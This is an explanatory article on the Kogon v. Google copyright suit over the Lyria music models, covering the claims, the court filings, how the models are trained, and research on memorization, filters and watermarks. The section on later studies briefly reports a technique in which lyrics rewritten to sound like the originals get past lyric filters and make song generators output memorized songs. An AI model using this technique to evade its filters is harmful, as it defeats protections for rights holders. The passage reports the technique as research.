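# Kogon v. Google: The Independent Musicians' Lawsuit over the Lyria AI Music Generator

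## Who is suing Google, over what, and where does the case stand?

Ten independent musicians and one band's company filed *Kogon v. Google* on March 6, 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, in Chicago. They allege that Google copied their music from YouTube and other sources, without asking or paying, to train Lyria, a family of AI models that turn a written request into finished music with singing. Google's lawyers call the training claim an "unsupported hypothesis", which is not a denial, and have asked the judge to dismiss the whole case. Both sides had filed their written arguments on that request by late July 2026.

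Many people have sued AI companies for copying, but Google is an unusual defendant because it also owns YouTube. It already had the music on its own servers, under terms of service that its lawyers now interpret as permission.

### The musicians and their lawyers

Sam Kogon, the first named plaintiff, is a New York singer and songwriter who released albums in 2015 and 2016 and an EP in 2022. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the suit, says he has also done session work with Al Jardine of the Beach Boys and for a time fronted the revival of the Left Banke, a 1960s group. Part of his income comes from sync licensing, the sale of rights to use music in film, television, advertising or games.

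David Woulard is a military veteran and Chicago firefighter who writes and sings for the indie R&B band Attack the Sound. The band has released ten singles and a six-track project since 2019, and its company, Attack the Sound LLC, is the only plaintiff that is a company. Woulard records in Illinois, which matters because several of the claims rest on Illinois statutes. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) describes Woulard as the leader of the group of artists suing Google, and Google as the fourth AI developer they have targeted. All but one of the present plaintiffs had already sued the AI music startups Suno and Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*. They filed those suits in October 2025 in the same Chicago court, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge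 refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*.

Plaintiff Magnus Fiennes is a Los Angeles composer who has created more than 240 hours of music. He scores the BBC series *Death in Paradise*, has written for Coca-Cola and Ford commercials, and has worked with Shakira and the Spice Girls. He also owns the publishing and recording rights to the music of *Freefonix*, a children's cartoon whose 40 episodes are all on YouTube. He earns his living from sync fees, commissioned scores and production music, so he would probably be the first of the plaintiffs to lose work to a cheap music generator.

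The other plaintiffs are less well known. Stan and James Burjek, father and son, make folk rock and shoegaze in a home studio in Shorewood, Illinois. Berk Ergoz, Hamza Jilani, Maatkara Wilson and Arjun Singh play in Directrix, a Chicago band that began in Dubai. Michael Mell is an Atlanta producer whose listed work goes back to 2006. Loevy & Loevy says that neither the Burjeks nor the members of Directrix make music full time.

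An American copyright owner generally cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work. When Mell and the four members of Directrix sued, they stated that they "have filed or will promptly file" their applications. In its brief, Google (2026) asks the judge to dismiss their copyright claims for that reason, citing *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision that an application alone is not enough. The objection looks strong, but its effect would be limited, because the five could sue again once their works are registered and Google does not raise it against the other six plaintiffs.

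Ross Kimbarovsky leads the team from Loevy & Loevy, a Chicago firm. Google has hired Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, with Andrew Schapiro as lead trial lawyer. The judge is Sunil R. Harjani, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Sunil R. Harjani assigned Kogon v. Google* (2026) reported four days after the filing. Google's brief cites two of Harjani's earlier decisions, one in its argument about biometric data and the other in its argument about the use of people's identities.

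### What Google sells

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced the first Lyria in partnership with YouTube in November 2023. Lyria 2 followed in April 2025. The suit centers on Lyria 3, which Google launched on February 18, 2026 inside Gemini, its AI assistant app with more than 750 million monthly users.

Lyria 3 users type a genre, mood or situation, or supply a picture, and get a track of up to 30 seconds with instruments, lyrics and vocals. They can ask for a male or female singer and pick from preset voices that Google describes with words like "gravelly" and "breathy". The model generates vocals in at least eight languages. Gemini users get a limited number of free tracks a day, and subscribers get more.

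The musicians argue that they lose money because Lyria 3's thirty-second clips are long enough to use in advertisements. Loevy & Loevy point out that people who buy sync music look for a mood, genre, tempo and duration, which are what a user types into Lyria 3. The argument makes economic sense. Google's lawyers reply, at least on the claims about ownership labels and access controls, that the musicians describe no actual lost sale or license fee.

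Users can generate full-length songs on ProducerAI, a web platform formerly called Riffusion that has free and paid plans. Google introduced it as a Google product on February 24, 2026 and has since renamed it Google Flow Music. The musicians object that ProducerAI shows the user's account name next to each track and tells users that they own the output. They also object to SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-made material, because listeners cannot hear it. Google says that filters check Lyria 3's output against existing content, but concedes that the approach "might not be foolproof".

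Kimbarovsky and Schapiro's *Joint Initial Status Report* (2026), from the two firms' lawyers, gives a longer list of the products at issue. It includes Dream Track, which puts AI music into YouTube's tools for video makers, and Magenta RealTime, a mostly instrumental model that anyone can download. Magenta RealTime's inclusion is odd because Loevy & Loevy elsewhere cite it as the model that Google built the right way, from about 190,000 hours of stock music, to show that Google could have done the same for Lyria.

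### Two copyrights and sixteen counts

A recorded song carries two copyrights, one for the composition (the melody, harmony and lyrics) and one for the sound recording (a particular performance). A company that copies an audio file copies both, whereas recording a cover version uses only the composition. Signed artists often own neither copyright outright, but these plaintiffs mostly write, perform and release their own material, and they say they hold both kinds of rights.

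Their complaint contains sixteen counts, each a separate legal claim.

| Group | Counts | What the musicians allege | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | I–IV | Google reproduced and distributed sound recordings, and reproduced lyrics and the music of compositions | Copyright Act |
| Stripped labels, access controls and users' infringement | V–IX | Google removed ownership information (V), bypassed access controls (VI) and attached false ownership information to outputs (VII); it also answers for infringement by users (VIII, IX) | Digital Millennium Copyright Act (V–VII); Copyright Act (VIII, IX) |
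| Voice, identity and advertising | X–XIV, XVI | Google implied false endorsements (X), advertised falsely (XI), took voiceprints (XII), exploited voices and identities (XIII) and misled the market (XIV, XVI) | Lanham Act (X, XI); four Illinois statutes |
| Unjust enrichment | XV | Google kept value that it drew from the musicians' works, voices and identities | Illinois common law |

The case centers on the four direct-copying counts. Lyrics have a separate count because the musicians allege that Google took in the words as text, apart from any audio. The distribution count concerns copies that Google allegedly passed to third parties.

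Copyright management information (CMI) identifies a work through details such as its artist, title, owner and recording code. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids removing or falsifying CMI in certain circumstances, and separately forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Counts VIII and IX concern secondary liability, which is responsibility for infringement by others, in this case the people who use Google's generators. Contributory liability covers helping or encouraging the infringer, while vicarious liability covers profiting from infringement that one had the power to stop.

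The third group of claims relies on the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and misleading advertising, and on several Illinois statutes. One of these, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires a company to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, which is a measurement of a voice that can identify the speaker. The other Illinois statutes cover publicity rights, deceptive trade practices and consumer fraud. Google argues that federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, nearly all of these state claims.

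For all this the musicians want money, a share of Google's profits, and an order that could reach as far as the models themselves.

### Host, enforcer and competitor

Throughout the sixteen counts, Loevy & Loevy argues that Google hosts the world's music, runs the system that protects it from copying, and now sells a replacement for it.

The protection system is Content ID. A rights holder who joins it gives YouTube a full-length copy of a recording, along with at least the title, artist and record label. YouTube computes a digital fingerprint from the audio and compares every new upload with the fingerprints it has stored. When an upload matches, YouTube may block the video, run advertisements on it for the rights holder's benefit, or only track how many people watch, depending on the rights holder's settings. The musicians say Content ID holds more than 50 million reference files.

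The musicians use Content ID to make two arguments. The first is that Google would have a hard time claiming it couldn't tell who owned the songs, as a startup that scrapes music off the internet might, because it keeps a database that links recordings to their owners. The second is that Google betrayed people by training Lyria on recordings they had handed over for protection. This argument is much weaker. The musicians make the allegation "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but don't know it first-hand. The existence of Content ID proves only that Google could have used the files. The complaint's biographical paragraphs list each musician's releases and streaming services, but they don't mention a Content ID reference file belonging to any of them.

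Google's lawyers also cite Content ID in its defense. Some of the DMCA claims require proof that Google knew it was helping or hiding infringement, and the lawyers argue that a company with that purpose would be unlikely to run a free service for catching infringers. Both sides cite the $8 billion that YouTube paid the music industry in the year to June 2025. Google presents it as evidence of what musicians gain from the platform, while Loevy & Loevy argue that it shows how much musicians depend on YouTube, since a working musician can hardly stay off it.

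The competition claim is easier to believe because it concerns publicly available products. Google supplies the generated music, hosts the human music, and runs the system that recommends both to listeners. Dream Track brings the two together on YouTube. This may not be unlawful, since competing with one's suppliers is generally legal, and the claim's strength depends mostly on the alleged copying.

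Loevy & Loevy also emphasize that Lyria's inventors went on to launch Udio. Google credited David Ding, Charlie Nash, Conor Durkan and Yaroslav Ganin as core contributors to the first Lyria, and all four left within months. The Recording Industry Association of America, the record labels' trade body, sued Udio in June 2024. Udio settled with Universal Music Group in October 2025, and Google launched Lyria 3 less than four months later. The musicians say Google saw its former staff get sued and carried on regardless. That may help them show that Google understood the risk, but it does little to show whose songs Lyria was trained on.

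Google's ownership of YouTube is the strongest fact for both the musicians and Google. Millions of musicians gave Google a license under YouTube's terms of service, and Suno and Udio have no such license. Loevy & Loevy, the musicians' law firm, anticipated this argument in the complaint, writing, "A terms-of-service provision is not a training license."

### What the judge has to decide first

The suit is a proposed class action. The eleven plaintiffs want to sue on behalf of a large group of people with similar claims, divided into a main class and several subclasses, but they represent only themselves unless Harjani certifies a class. Google says he cannot properly do so, a dispute that will come later in the case.

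The judge must now decide Google's motion to dismiss. At this stage he assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong, without hearing witnesses or weighing evidence. He also decides whether the plaintiffs have standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that entitles them to sue. Google wants the case dismissed "with prejudice", which would prevent the musicians from fixing their complaint and trying again.

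A judge does not have to accept speculation as fact, and Google's lawyers say the musicians offer little else. They argue that the only reason to believe Lyria was trained on these particular songs is that the songs were on YouTube at the time. The musicians make this allegation on information and belief. They probably could not plead it any other way, because Google has never published a list of the recordings it used. Any such list would come out in discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Google has said it will ask the judge to postpone discovery until he rules on the motion.

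The judge may also read documents that the complaint relies on, even if the plaintiffs did not attach them. Google has used this exception to submit YouTube's terms of service to Harjani.

The table of contents of Google's brief shows where the company thinks it can win early. Its lawyers attack twelve of the sixteen counts one by one but have no separate section on the four direct-copying counts. Against those four, they rely on the YouTube license and the missing registrations of Mell and Directrix. The motion does not argue fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying, though the *Joint Initial Status Report* lists it among Google's planned defenses.

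If Harjani decides that he cannot settle the license's meaning without evidence, the direct-copying claims of Kogon, Woulard, Attack the Sound, the Burjeks and Fiennes will probably go forward, even if Google wins every other point. They could still fail because Google repeatedly complains about the lack of proof that it used these songs, and Harjani could consider that objection even though Google doesn't give it a separate section.

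### The case so far

- **March 6, 2026.** The musicians file their complaint, 118 pages long, and demand a jury. Law360's *Kogon et al v. Google, LLC* (2026) gives the case number as 1:26-cv-02582.
- **May 27.** The two sides file their joint status report. Google announces that it will seek dismissal of everything and a pause in discovery, and the musicians say that they will oppose the pause. The lawyers estimate a trial of 80 to 120 hours. They have held no settlement talks.
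- **June 8.** Google files its motion to dismiss, with a declaration from Schapiro that attaches the terms of service.
- **June 29.** MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026) reports the musicians' opposition. They argue that YouTube's terms do not stretch to training a competing generator, and that a declaration from Google's own lawyer cannot establish, at this stage, that they agreed to those terms.
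- **July 23.** MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims* (2026) reports Google's reply. Google maintains that the license covers its use of the songs even if the musicians have properly alleged that it trained on them.

The reply is the latest known filing. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) still had the case on Harjani's list on August 31. No ruling on the motion, discovery order or amended complaint is known, though the docket may have entries from September onward.

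## How does a music generator learn from recordings, and can it repeat them?

A music generator is a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train the network by running recordings through it and adjusting the parameters to reduce its prediction errors. After training, it can produce new music without going back to the recordings, though it sometimes reproduces parts of them.

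Google has published this process in detail for its older systems but only in outline for Lyria 3. The musicians therefore assume that Lyria 3 works much like its predecessors, chiefly MusicLM, a text-to-music model from 2023. That is a reasonable guess, but Google's description of Lyria 3 contradicts it on one point.

### One clip's way through MusicLM

MusicLM works with mono sound at 24,000 measurements a second, so a thirty-second clip of a song starts as a list of 720,000 numbers. In *MusicLM* (2023), Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues shortened such lists with SoundStream, a neural codec, which is a network that compresses audio and can rebuild it.

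SoundStream summarizes the sound fifty times a second and finds the closest match to each summary in a codebook of 1,024 entries. It then finds the closest match to whatever the first one missed in a second codebook, and repeats this through twelve codebooks. The numbers of the chosen entries are the tokens. That makes 600 tokens a second, or 18,000 for the clip. Identifying one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so the clip now fills 180,000 bits, or about 22 kilobytes. Ordinary 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate would need 64 times as much. SoundStream's decoder can still turn the tokens back into music that sounds much like the original.

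These "acoustic" tokens capture fine detail, but a model that predicts them directly is worse at keeping a piece coherent. Agostinelli and colleagues added 25 "semantic" tokens a second, or 750 for the clip, taken from w2v-BERT, a network that learns by guessing hidden stretches of audio. When they kept the semantic tokens fixed and regenerated the acoustic ones, the results tended to share the genre, the rhythm and part of the main melody, but differed in reverb, distortion and sometimes instrument. Very roughly, the semantic tokens hold more of the composition and the acoustic tokens more of the recording, so a pipeline like MusicLM's involves both copyrights in a song.

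The last ingredient is a set of 12 tokens that summarize the style of the whole clip. They come from MuLan, a separate model that links sound to words.

Training is then a guessing game in two stages:

- **Semantic stage:** *p*(next semantic token | earlier semantic tokens, MuLan tokens)
- **Acoustic stage:** *p*(next acoustic token | earlier acoustic tokens, semantic tokens, MuLan tokens)

Here *p* is the probability that the network assigns to each possible next token. When it assigns a low probability to the real next token, the training software adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. The researchers split the acoustic stage further into two networks, one for the first four codebooks and one for the remaining eight. They trained the semantic stage on random 30-second excerpts, the acoustic stage on 10-second excerpts, and its finest part on 3-second excerpts. They went through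 the collection several times.

A network that had memorized the clip would score perfectly on it, so this kind of training does not by itself discourage memorization. The network's limited storage capacity mostly prevents it. MusicLM's semantic stage has 430 million parameters, while its training music comes to roughly 25 billion semantic tokens.

### How words steer the sound

*MuLan* (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes two networks trained together. One takes ten seconds of audio as a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each band of frequencies is at each moment, and the other takes text. Each produces a list of 128 numbers, and they are trained to give a recording and its description similar lists.

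The researchers fed in up to 6,144 pairs of audio and text at a time and, for each pair *i*, minimized

−log [ *h*(audio *i*, text *i*) ÷ Σ ( *h*(audio *i*, text *j*) + *h*(audio *j*, text *i*) ) ],

where the sum runs over all the other pairs *j*. The score *h*(*a*, *b*) is exp(*a*·*b*/τ), which is large when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The temperature τ is a number between 0 and 1 that the networks also learn. The loss falls when a song scores well with its own description and badly with everyone else's.

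The text came from the titles, tags, descriptions, comments and playlist names associated with the videos that supplied the music. The tags included artist names and song titles as well as genres and moods. Typing an artist's name into a system built on MuLan could therefore make the output sound more like that artist, even if nobody designed the system for imitation.

With MuLan, Google didn't have to write captions for MusicLM's training music. During training, MuLan's audio network supplied the 12 style tokens. When a user types a request, MuLan's text network supplies them instead, and MusicLM generates semantic tokens, then acoustic tokens, then sound. MusicLM picks each token partly at random, so the same request gives different songs. For longer pieces, it continues from the last 15 seconds, adding 15 more at a time.

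### What Google has published about Lyria

Google has published much less about the models it sells. Google Cloud's developer page *Lyria 2* lists the model's input (text) and output (up to 32.8 seconds of audio) but does not cover training. The best-documented member of the family is Lyria RealTime, which generates a continuous stream of music that users can steer as it plays. In *Live Music Models*, Google DeepMind's Lyria Team (2025) confirmed that this model predicts tokens and uses MuLan. The team also used software to separate its training music into vocals, bass, drums and other instruments, and measured each part.

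Lyria 3 has a different design. *Lyria 3* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card (a short public fact sheet), describes it in one sentence, which states that the system "utilizes latent diffusion". Latent diffusion also begins by compressing audio, but into continuous numbers called latents instead of entries from a codebook. In training, the software adds random noise to the latents, and the network learns to estimate the original latents. To make a song, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text.

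Loevy & Loevy allege, on information and belief, that Google cut recordings into clips, tokenized them and kept the results for later models. Lyria 3 probably uses latents, which are continuous numerical representations of audio, rather than tokens. The difference shouldn't weaken the musicians' case much, because latents must also hold enough of a recording for a decoder to play it back. It matters more for memorization, because tests on MusicLM, which uses tokens, provide little evidence about a model that uses latents.

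According to the card, Google trained Lyria 3 on "audio data" with text captions at different levels of detail, removed duplicates, filtered for quality and safety, and then tuned the model with feedback from people and automated critics. The card also covers later versions, presumably including Lyria 3.5, Google's current flagship, which makes full-length songs. Google DeepMind doesn't name any dataset or say how many hours of audio it used or how many parameters the model has. The card also doesn't mention lyrics as training material, which is relevant to the musicians' separate count about lyrics. A model that can sing requested words was presumably trained on recordings matched with their words, but Google hasn't confirmed this.

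Some coverage credits Google with more than it has said about its training data. *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists licensing the data among Google's precautions. But in the wording quoted in The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro*, Google also relies on its terms of service and "applicable law".

### What Magenta RealTime can show

Google has disclosed more about Magenta RealTime, a downloadable model related to Lyria RealTime. Magenta, Google's research project on music and AI, says the model has 800 million parameters and was trained on about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music. Its codec converts each second of stereo sound into 400 tokens. The model generates two seconds of music at a time, using a style summary and the previous ten seconds, so it cannot plan a verse and a chorus.

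The Lyria Team's training settings give an idea of how often such a model is trained on the same music. The team trained its model for 1.86 million steps, with 512 twelve-second examples in each step. That adds up to about 3.2 million hours of audio, or roughly 17 times the whole collection.

The musicians argue that the gap between Magenta RealTime's instrumentals and Lyria 3's polished vocals shows what Google gained from copyrighted recordings. The argument has some support, because Magenta itself attributes the model's patchy vocals to its training data. But Magenta RealTime also takes no lyrics as input, uses only the previous ten seconds of audio as context, and has to generate music as fast as it plays, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the data. Better vocals would also show only that Lyria 3 trained on singing, not whose singing it was.

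Magenta RealTime is a weaker example of clean licensing than the musicians need. They say that Google trained it on stock music "under permissive licenses", but Magenta's own page applies those licenses to the model's code and weights (its trained parameters) and describes the music only as "from multiple sources". The OSAI Index, which grades the openness of AI models, found no details of the training data. Stock music usually comes with a license, so Google may well have had the rights, but it hasn't published the terms. The model's successor, Magenta RealTime 2, came out in June 2026. It has 2.4 billion parameters and was trained on about 71,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music, again from sources that Google doesn't name.

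### Where the copies are

The copyright question is whether someone made a copy, and copies could have been made at several stages of the training pipeline. The table separates what Google has published from what the musicians infer.

| Step | MusicLM and MuLan | Lyria 3 | Is there a copy of the recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the audio | MuLan used the soundtracks of internet videos; Google hasn't named the source of MusicLM's music | "Audio data", with no source | Yes, unless the software reads a hosted file in place |
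| Cut it up | 30-second clips for MuLan; random 30-, 10- and 3-second excerpts for MusicLM | Unpublished; the musicians infer clips | Yes, of a part |
| Compress it | Tokens | Latents; the musicians allege tokens | Yes, in a form that a decoder can play |
| Attach words | Titles, tags, comments and playlist names for MuLan | Text captions | No, though the words may identify the recording |
| Train | Predict the next token, over several passes | Remove noise from latents | Briefly, in the computers' memory; lastingly only if the model memorizes it |
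| Keep files for later models | Unpublished | Unpublished; the musicians infer it | Yes, if it happened |
| Generate a song | Tokens become sound | Latents become sound | Only if the output repeats a recording |

The compressed files are probably the musicians' best target. A copy has to last for more than a moment to count under the Copyright Act, and Google could argue that data passing through a chip during training doesn't last that long. That argument would be harder to make about tokens or latents if Google saved them to disk. Saving them is the obvious way to avoid converting the audio again on every training pass, but Google hasn't published whether it did so for Lyria.

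The software took MusicLM's short excerpts from five million "clips" that average about 200 seconds, the length of a complete pop song, so training on excerpts doesn't mean that Google copied only excerpts. MuLan's clips were short, since Google took thirty seconds from each video, starting at the half-minute mark.

All of these copies would exist even if Lyria 3 never reproduced any part of anyone's song. So the direct-copying counts don't depend on memorization, though a recognizable song in Lyria 3's output would be strong evidence that the song was used in training.

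### Google's own test for memorized music

Agostinelli and colleagues tested MusicLM for memorization before publishing it. They picked training examples at random and gave the model's semantic stage each example's MuLan tokens and between zero and ten seconds of its semantic tokens. The model then generated the next five seconds, always choosing the most likely token, and the researchers compared the 125 tokens it produced with those from the original recording.

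Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, even with a ten-second prompt. Because different tokens can stand for similar sounds, the researchers also looked for near matches by counting how often each token appeared in the two sequences and calculating how much one set of counts would have to change to become the other. By this measure, about 1% of the examples matched approximately. The closest matches were mostly repetitive passages with few distinct tokens, and some may be loops or drones that any model would continue correctly.

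If these low rates held across all five million clips, up to 10,000 would match exactly and about 50,000 approximately. Not all of those would be audible copies, because the acoustic stage adds its own variation. The test also compared each continuation only with the song it came from, so it would have missed a passage copied from another song.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on how well the near-match method works. The team generated 994 single-instrument tracks with its own model, MixAudio, and used four search tools to look for similar tracks in the training data. Three listeners judged the 171 tracks that at least one tool had flagged, and confirmed 32 reproductions. A test like MusicLM's found one of the 32 and flagged 33 unrelated tracks. The team's own tool, musicDNA, which compares compositions, found 29.

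This comparison isn't neutral. The listeners were among the study's authors, most of whom work for the company behind musicDNA, and they applied the test to MixAudio's tokens, which differ from MusicLM's semantic tokens. In all but one of the 32 cases, the matching training track was also a duplicate of the recording used as the prompt, so the model may have been following the prompt rather than reproducing memorized music. Still, the test missed 31 of the 32 known cases, so it is poor support for the claim that a model rarely repeats its training music.

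### What later studies found

Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, observe that few developers measure memorization. One exception is YuE, an open model that generates songs with vocals. *YuE* (2025) describes a demanding test in which the model received a 30-second audio prompt and the original lyrics. The developers compared 1,200 training samples with 1,200 generated ones, scoring every possible pair for melodic similarity. The top 1% of scores were well below those for known cover versions, and the developers concluded that YuE recombines patterns and doesn't memorize whole samples.

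That conclusion is too strong. Pairing everything with everything gives 1.44 million pairs, so the top 1% contains 14,400. A few dozen near-copies would hardly show among them, but those near-copies are what matter for copyright.

Researchers have identified conditions that make repetition more likely. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a study of how song generators represent artists, cites research on other kinds of models in which duplicates in the training data and very specific captions led to copying. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in music. Their one reproduction that didn't involve a duplicate appeared in all eight attempts when they supplied the accompaniment from training, and in none of eight without it. Modrzejewski and colleagues also describe an attack on song generators that uses lyrics rewritten to sound like the originals. The rewritten lyrics get past lyric filters,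 and the models still produce the memorized songs.

Lyria 3 uses latent diffusion, which can also reproduce training examples. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) shows mathematically that when an image generator has learned a pairing of caption and image well enough, the caption can lead it to that image from the first step of removing noise. Google trained Lyria 3 on captioned audio, so the same could happen with a prompt that closely matches a training caption. Google removed duplicates from the training data, which should make this rarer, but nobody has published a measurement of how often Lyria 3 does it.

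The musicians could try prompting Lyria 3 with their own lyrics and descriptions of their songs. A match would help their case a great deal, but a failure wouldn't clear Google, because a model is much less likely to memorize an independent band's single than a hit that exists online in many copies, covers and edits.

A German court has already treated memorized songs as copies inside the model. In GEMA v. Suno, brought by Germany's music collecting society, the Munich Regional Court ruled on July 31, 2026 on six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that fairly simple prompts were enough to make Suno output the works, and that nobody disputed that Suno had trained on them. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the works as parameters, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses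 GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The judgment isn't final and doesn't bind Judge Harjani. In the Chicago musicians' case, Google hasn't admitted to comparable outputs and no court has found any.

### What filters and watermarks can catch

Google has not published what Lyria 3's output filter compares, how close a match has to be, or whose music is in the reference collection, all of which determine what the filter can catch. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, a general-purpose audio tool that mostly responded to the character of the sound found only one of the 32 reproductions. A filter like that could block a copied recording but miss the same melody with a new singer and different instruments. Lyria 3's filter also can't protect independent musicians whose songs aren't in its reference collection.

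The Decoder reports that Google also says Lyria 3 Pro uses an artist's name in a prompt as inspiration and doesn't imitate the artist. This precaution covers style and wouldn't stop the model from repeating a melody when the prompt names no one.

Developers can also intervene earlier, while the model is generating. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a way to steer a diffusion model away from memorized material. Google hasn't said whether it uses anything similar. Both methods change what users hear but not the model's parameters, so neither would help in a court that, like the Munich court, treated the parameters as a copy.

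The filter could even help the musicians. If Google logs the outputs it blocks and the songs they matched, those logs would be worth requesting in discovery. A match wouldn't prove that a song was in the training data, since two pieces can share a common chord progression, but repeated close matches to an obscure recording would be hard to explain if the model hadn't been trained on it.

The SynthID watermark lets someone with the right detector check whether a track came from Google's generator. It can't show which songs the model learned from or whether the track copies one of them, because original and copied melodies get the same mark. Modrzejewski and colleagues add that watermarks are reliable only under the conditions in which people have tested them, and that passing a track through another neural codec was the hardest case for the methods in one benchmark.

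Musicians can also watermark their own recordings. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite research on doing this before a developer trains on the recordings, so that traces of the watermark show up in the model's output. It only works for music that was watermarked before the developer copied it.

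## What shows that Google trained on YouTube music, and on these songs?

Google almost certainly trained at least one of its music models on YouTube audio, and it probably trained Lyria on YouTube audio too. But nobody outside the company has shown that any song by Sam Kogon or the other plaintiffs was in the training data. The musicians infer that their songs were included because Google's collections are large and the songs are on YouTube.

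### Two papers and a muddled number

The best evidence comes from Google's researchers. For MuLan, the 2022 model that matches music to words, Huang and colleagues began with 50 million "internet music videos". They took a 30-second clip from each and used a music detector to discard clips that were less than half music. That left about 44 million clips, or roughly 367,000 hours, which is consistent with the "nearly 370K" hours they report.

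For MusicLM, the music generator that followed in January 2023, Agostinelli and colleagues used five million clips totaling 280,000 hours, or about 3.4 minutes per clip.

In the first paragraph of the complaint, Loevy & Loevy accuse Google of copying "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". This combines the clip count for MuLan with the hours for MusicLM.

| | MuLan | MusicLM | First paragraph of the complaint |
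|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | About 44 million | 5 million | 44 million |
| Hours | Nearly 370,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| Average clip | 30 seconds | 202 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Source given | "Internet music videos" | None | "Google's own published research" |

The slip is mostly harmless, because the lawyers give each paper's figures correctly later on and their muddled version understates MuLan's hours. The bigger problem is that neither paper describes Lyria 3, which Google launched three years after the MusicLM paper. Loevy & Loevy allege on information and belief that Lyria's datasets are "substantially larger" than the published ones, but elsewhere they state as fact that Lyria 3 trained on "tens of millions of copyrighted recordings". Google has published no such number for Lyria 3, so the lawyers seem to have taken it from MuLan.

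### Where the papers' music came from

Huang and colleagues don't name the website that hosted their 50 million videos, but YouTube seems the only plausible candidate. The videos had tags, descriptions and comments, and people had put them into 171 million playlists. The researchers also tested MuLan on 7,000 expert-made playlists from a "proprietary" collection, which presumably belonged to YouTube's music service.

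MuLan's documented training data includes some YouTube audio. Besides its main collection, the model trained on AudioSet, a public Google dataset of about two million ten-second clips, which Loevy & Loevy correctly trace to YouTube videos. AudioSet supplied a sixth of the examples in each training batch, but it is far smaller than the main collection. It holds only about 5,600 hours of audio, and roughly half of its clips are labeled "Music".

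The source of MusicLM's training music is harder to identify. Agostinelli and colleagues trained two of its components on the Free Music Archive, a library of openly licensed tracks, but they don't give a source for the five million clips. Clips of three or four minutes could be music video soundtracks or tracks from a licensed catalog. For an experiment in which users hum a tune, the researchers paired different versions of the same piece, such as covers and instrumentals. Google could have matched these versions using YouTube's data, though other catalogs also link covers to originals.

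MusicLM relied at least indirectly on the YouTube videos used to train MuLan, because MuLan supplied MusicLM's style information. Lyria RealTime also uses MuLan, so YouTube audio helped to build at least one Lyria model, unless Google first retrained MuLan on other music. Google hasn't said whether Lyria 3 uses MuLan.

The complaint cites two other Google datasets. YouTube-8M lists 6.1 million videos, and MusicCaps has 5,521 captioned music clips taken from AudioSet. They show that Google's researchers were accustomed to using YouTube as a data source, but not that Google trained a music generator on it. Agostinelli and colleagues used MusicCaps to evaluate MusicLM after training the model.

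### Which plaintiffs' songs could be in those datasets

The musicians say their works were on YouTube while Google was compiling the datasets it described, but dates or details in their own complaint make this doubtful for most of them.

Google published the MuLan paper in August 2022 and the MusicLM paper in January 2023. The Burjeks' listed releases begin in 2023, and their album came out that May. Directrix released its first listed album in March 2023. Those six plaintiffs' listed songs almost certainly came too late for either paper's dataset, though Google could have used them for Lyria 2 or Lyria 3.

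Michael Mell's listed music dates from 2006 and 2010, so it is old enough to have been used in training. The complaint's paragraph on where Mell's projects are available lists Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon, Pandora and Tidal, but not YouTube. The complaint does allege generally that all the plaintiffs' works are on YouTube.

That leaves Kogon, David Woulard and his band's company, and Magnus Fiennes. Their listed music is old enough to have been included, although a collection of music videos might not include episodes of Fiennes's children's cartoon.

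Even these four, though on YouTube, may not be in the dataset. YouTube holds more than 20 billion videos, according to Thubron in *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI*, so 50 million would be one in 400. The odds for a music video must be much better, because most YouTube videos aren't music, but nobody has published the figure needed to calculate them.

Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, and Google published both papers more than three years before the musicians filed their complaint. In many courts the three years start only when owners discover the copying, or should have discovered it, and Google's motion doesn't have a section on the time limit. But the musicians would be much safer if they could show that Google copied their songs for Lyria itself.

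### What ties commercial music to Lyria

The most direct account of Lyria's training comes from anonymous sources. In January 2024, Billboard reported that Google had trained its model on a large amount of music, including copyrighted major-label recordings, and had approached the rights holders only afterwards. RightsTech's *Google Trained Its AI on Copyrighted Music, Sources Say* (2024) reprinted the key passage. The model was apparently the first Lyria, since Tubefilter's *YouTube trained its AI using pop songs* (2024) links the dispute to Dream Track, the YouTube feature that Lyria powered.

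Loevy & Loevy say that Billboard had four sources with direct knowledge of the negotiations with the labels. This makes the report fairly credible, because people at those meetings could have heard about the training from Google, but they may not have known which files Google used or where it got them. The musicians argue that if Google treated the major labels this way, it would have taken even less care with independents. That is probably right about Google's attitude, but it doesn't show that any particular independent song was in the dataset.

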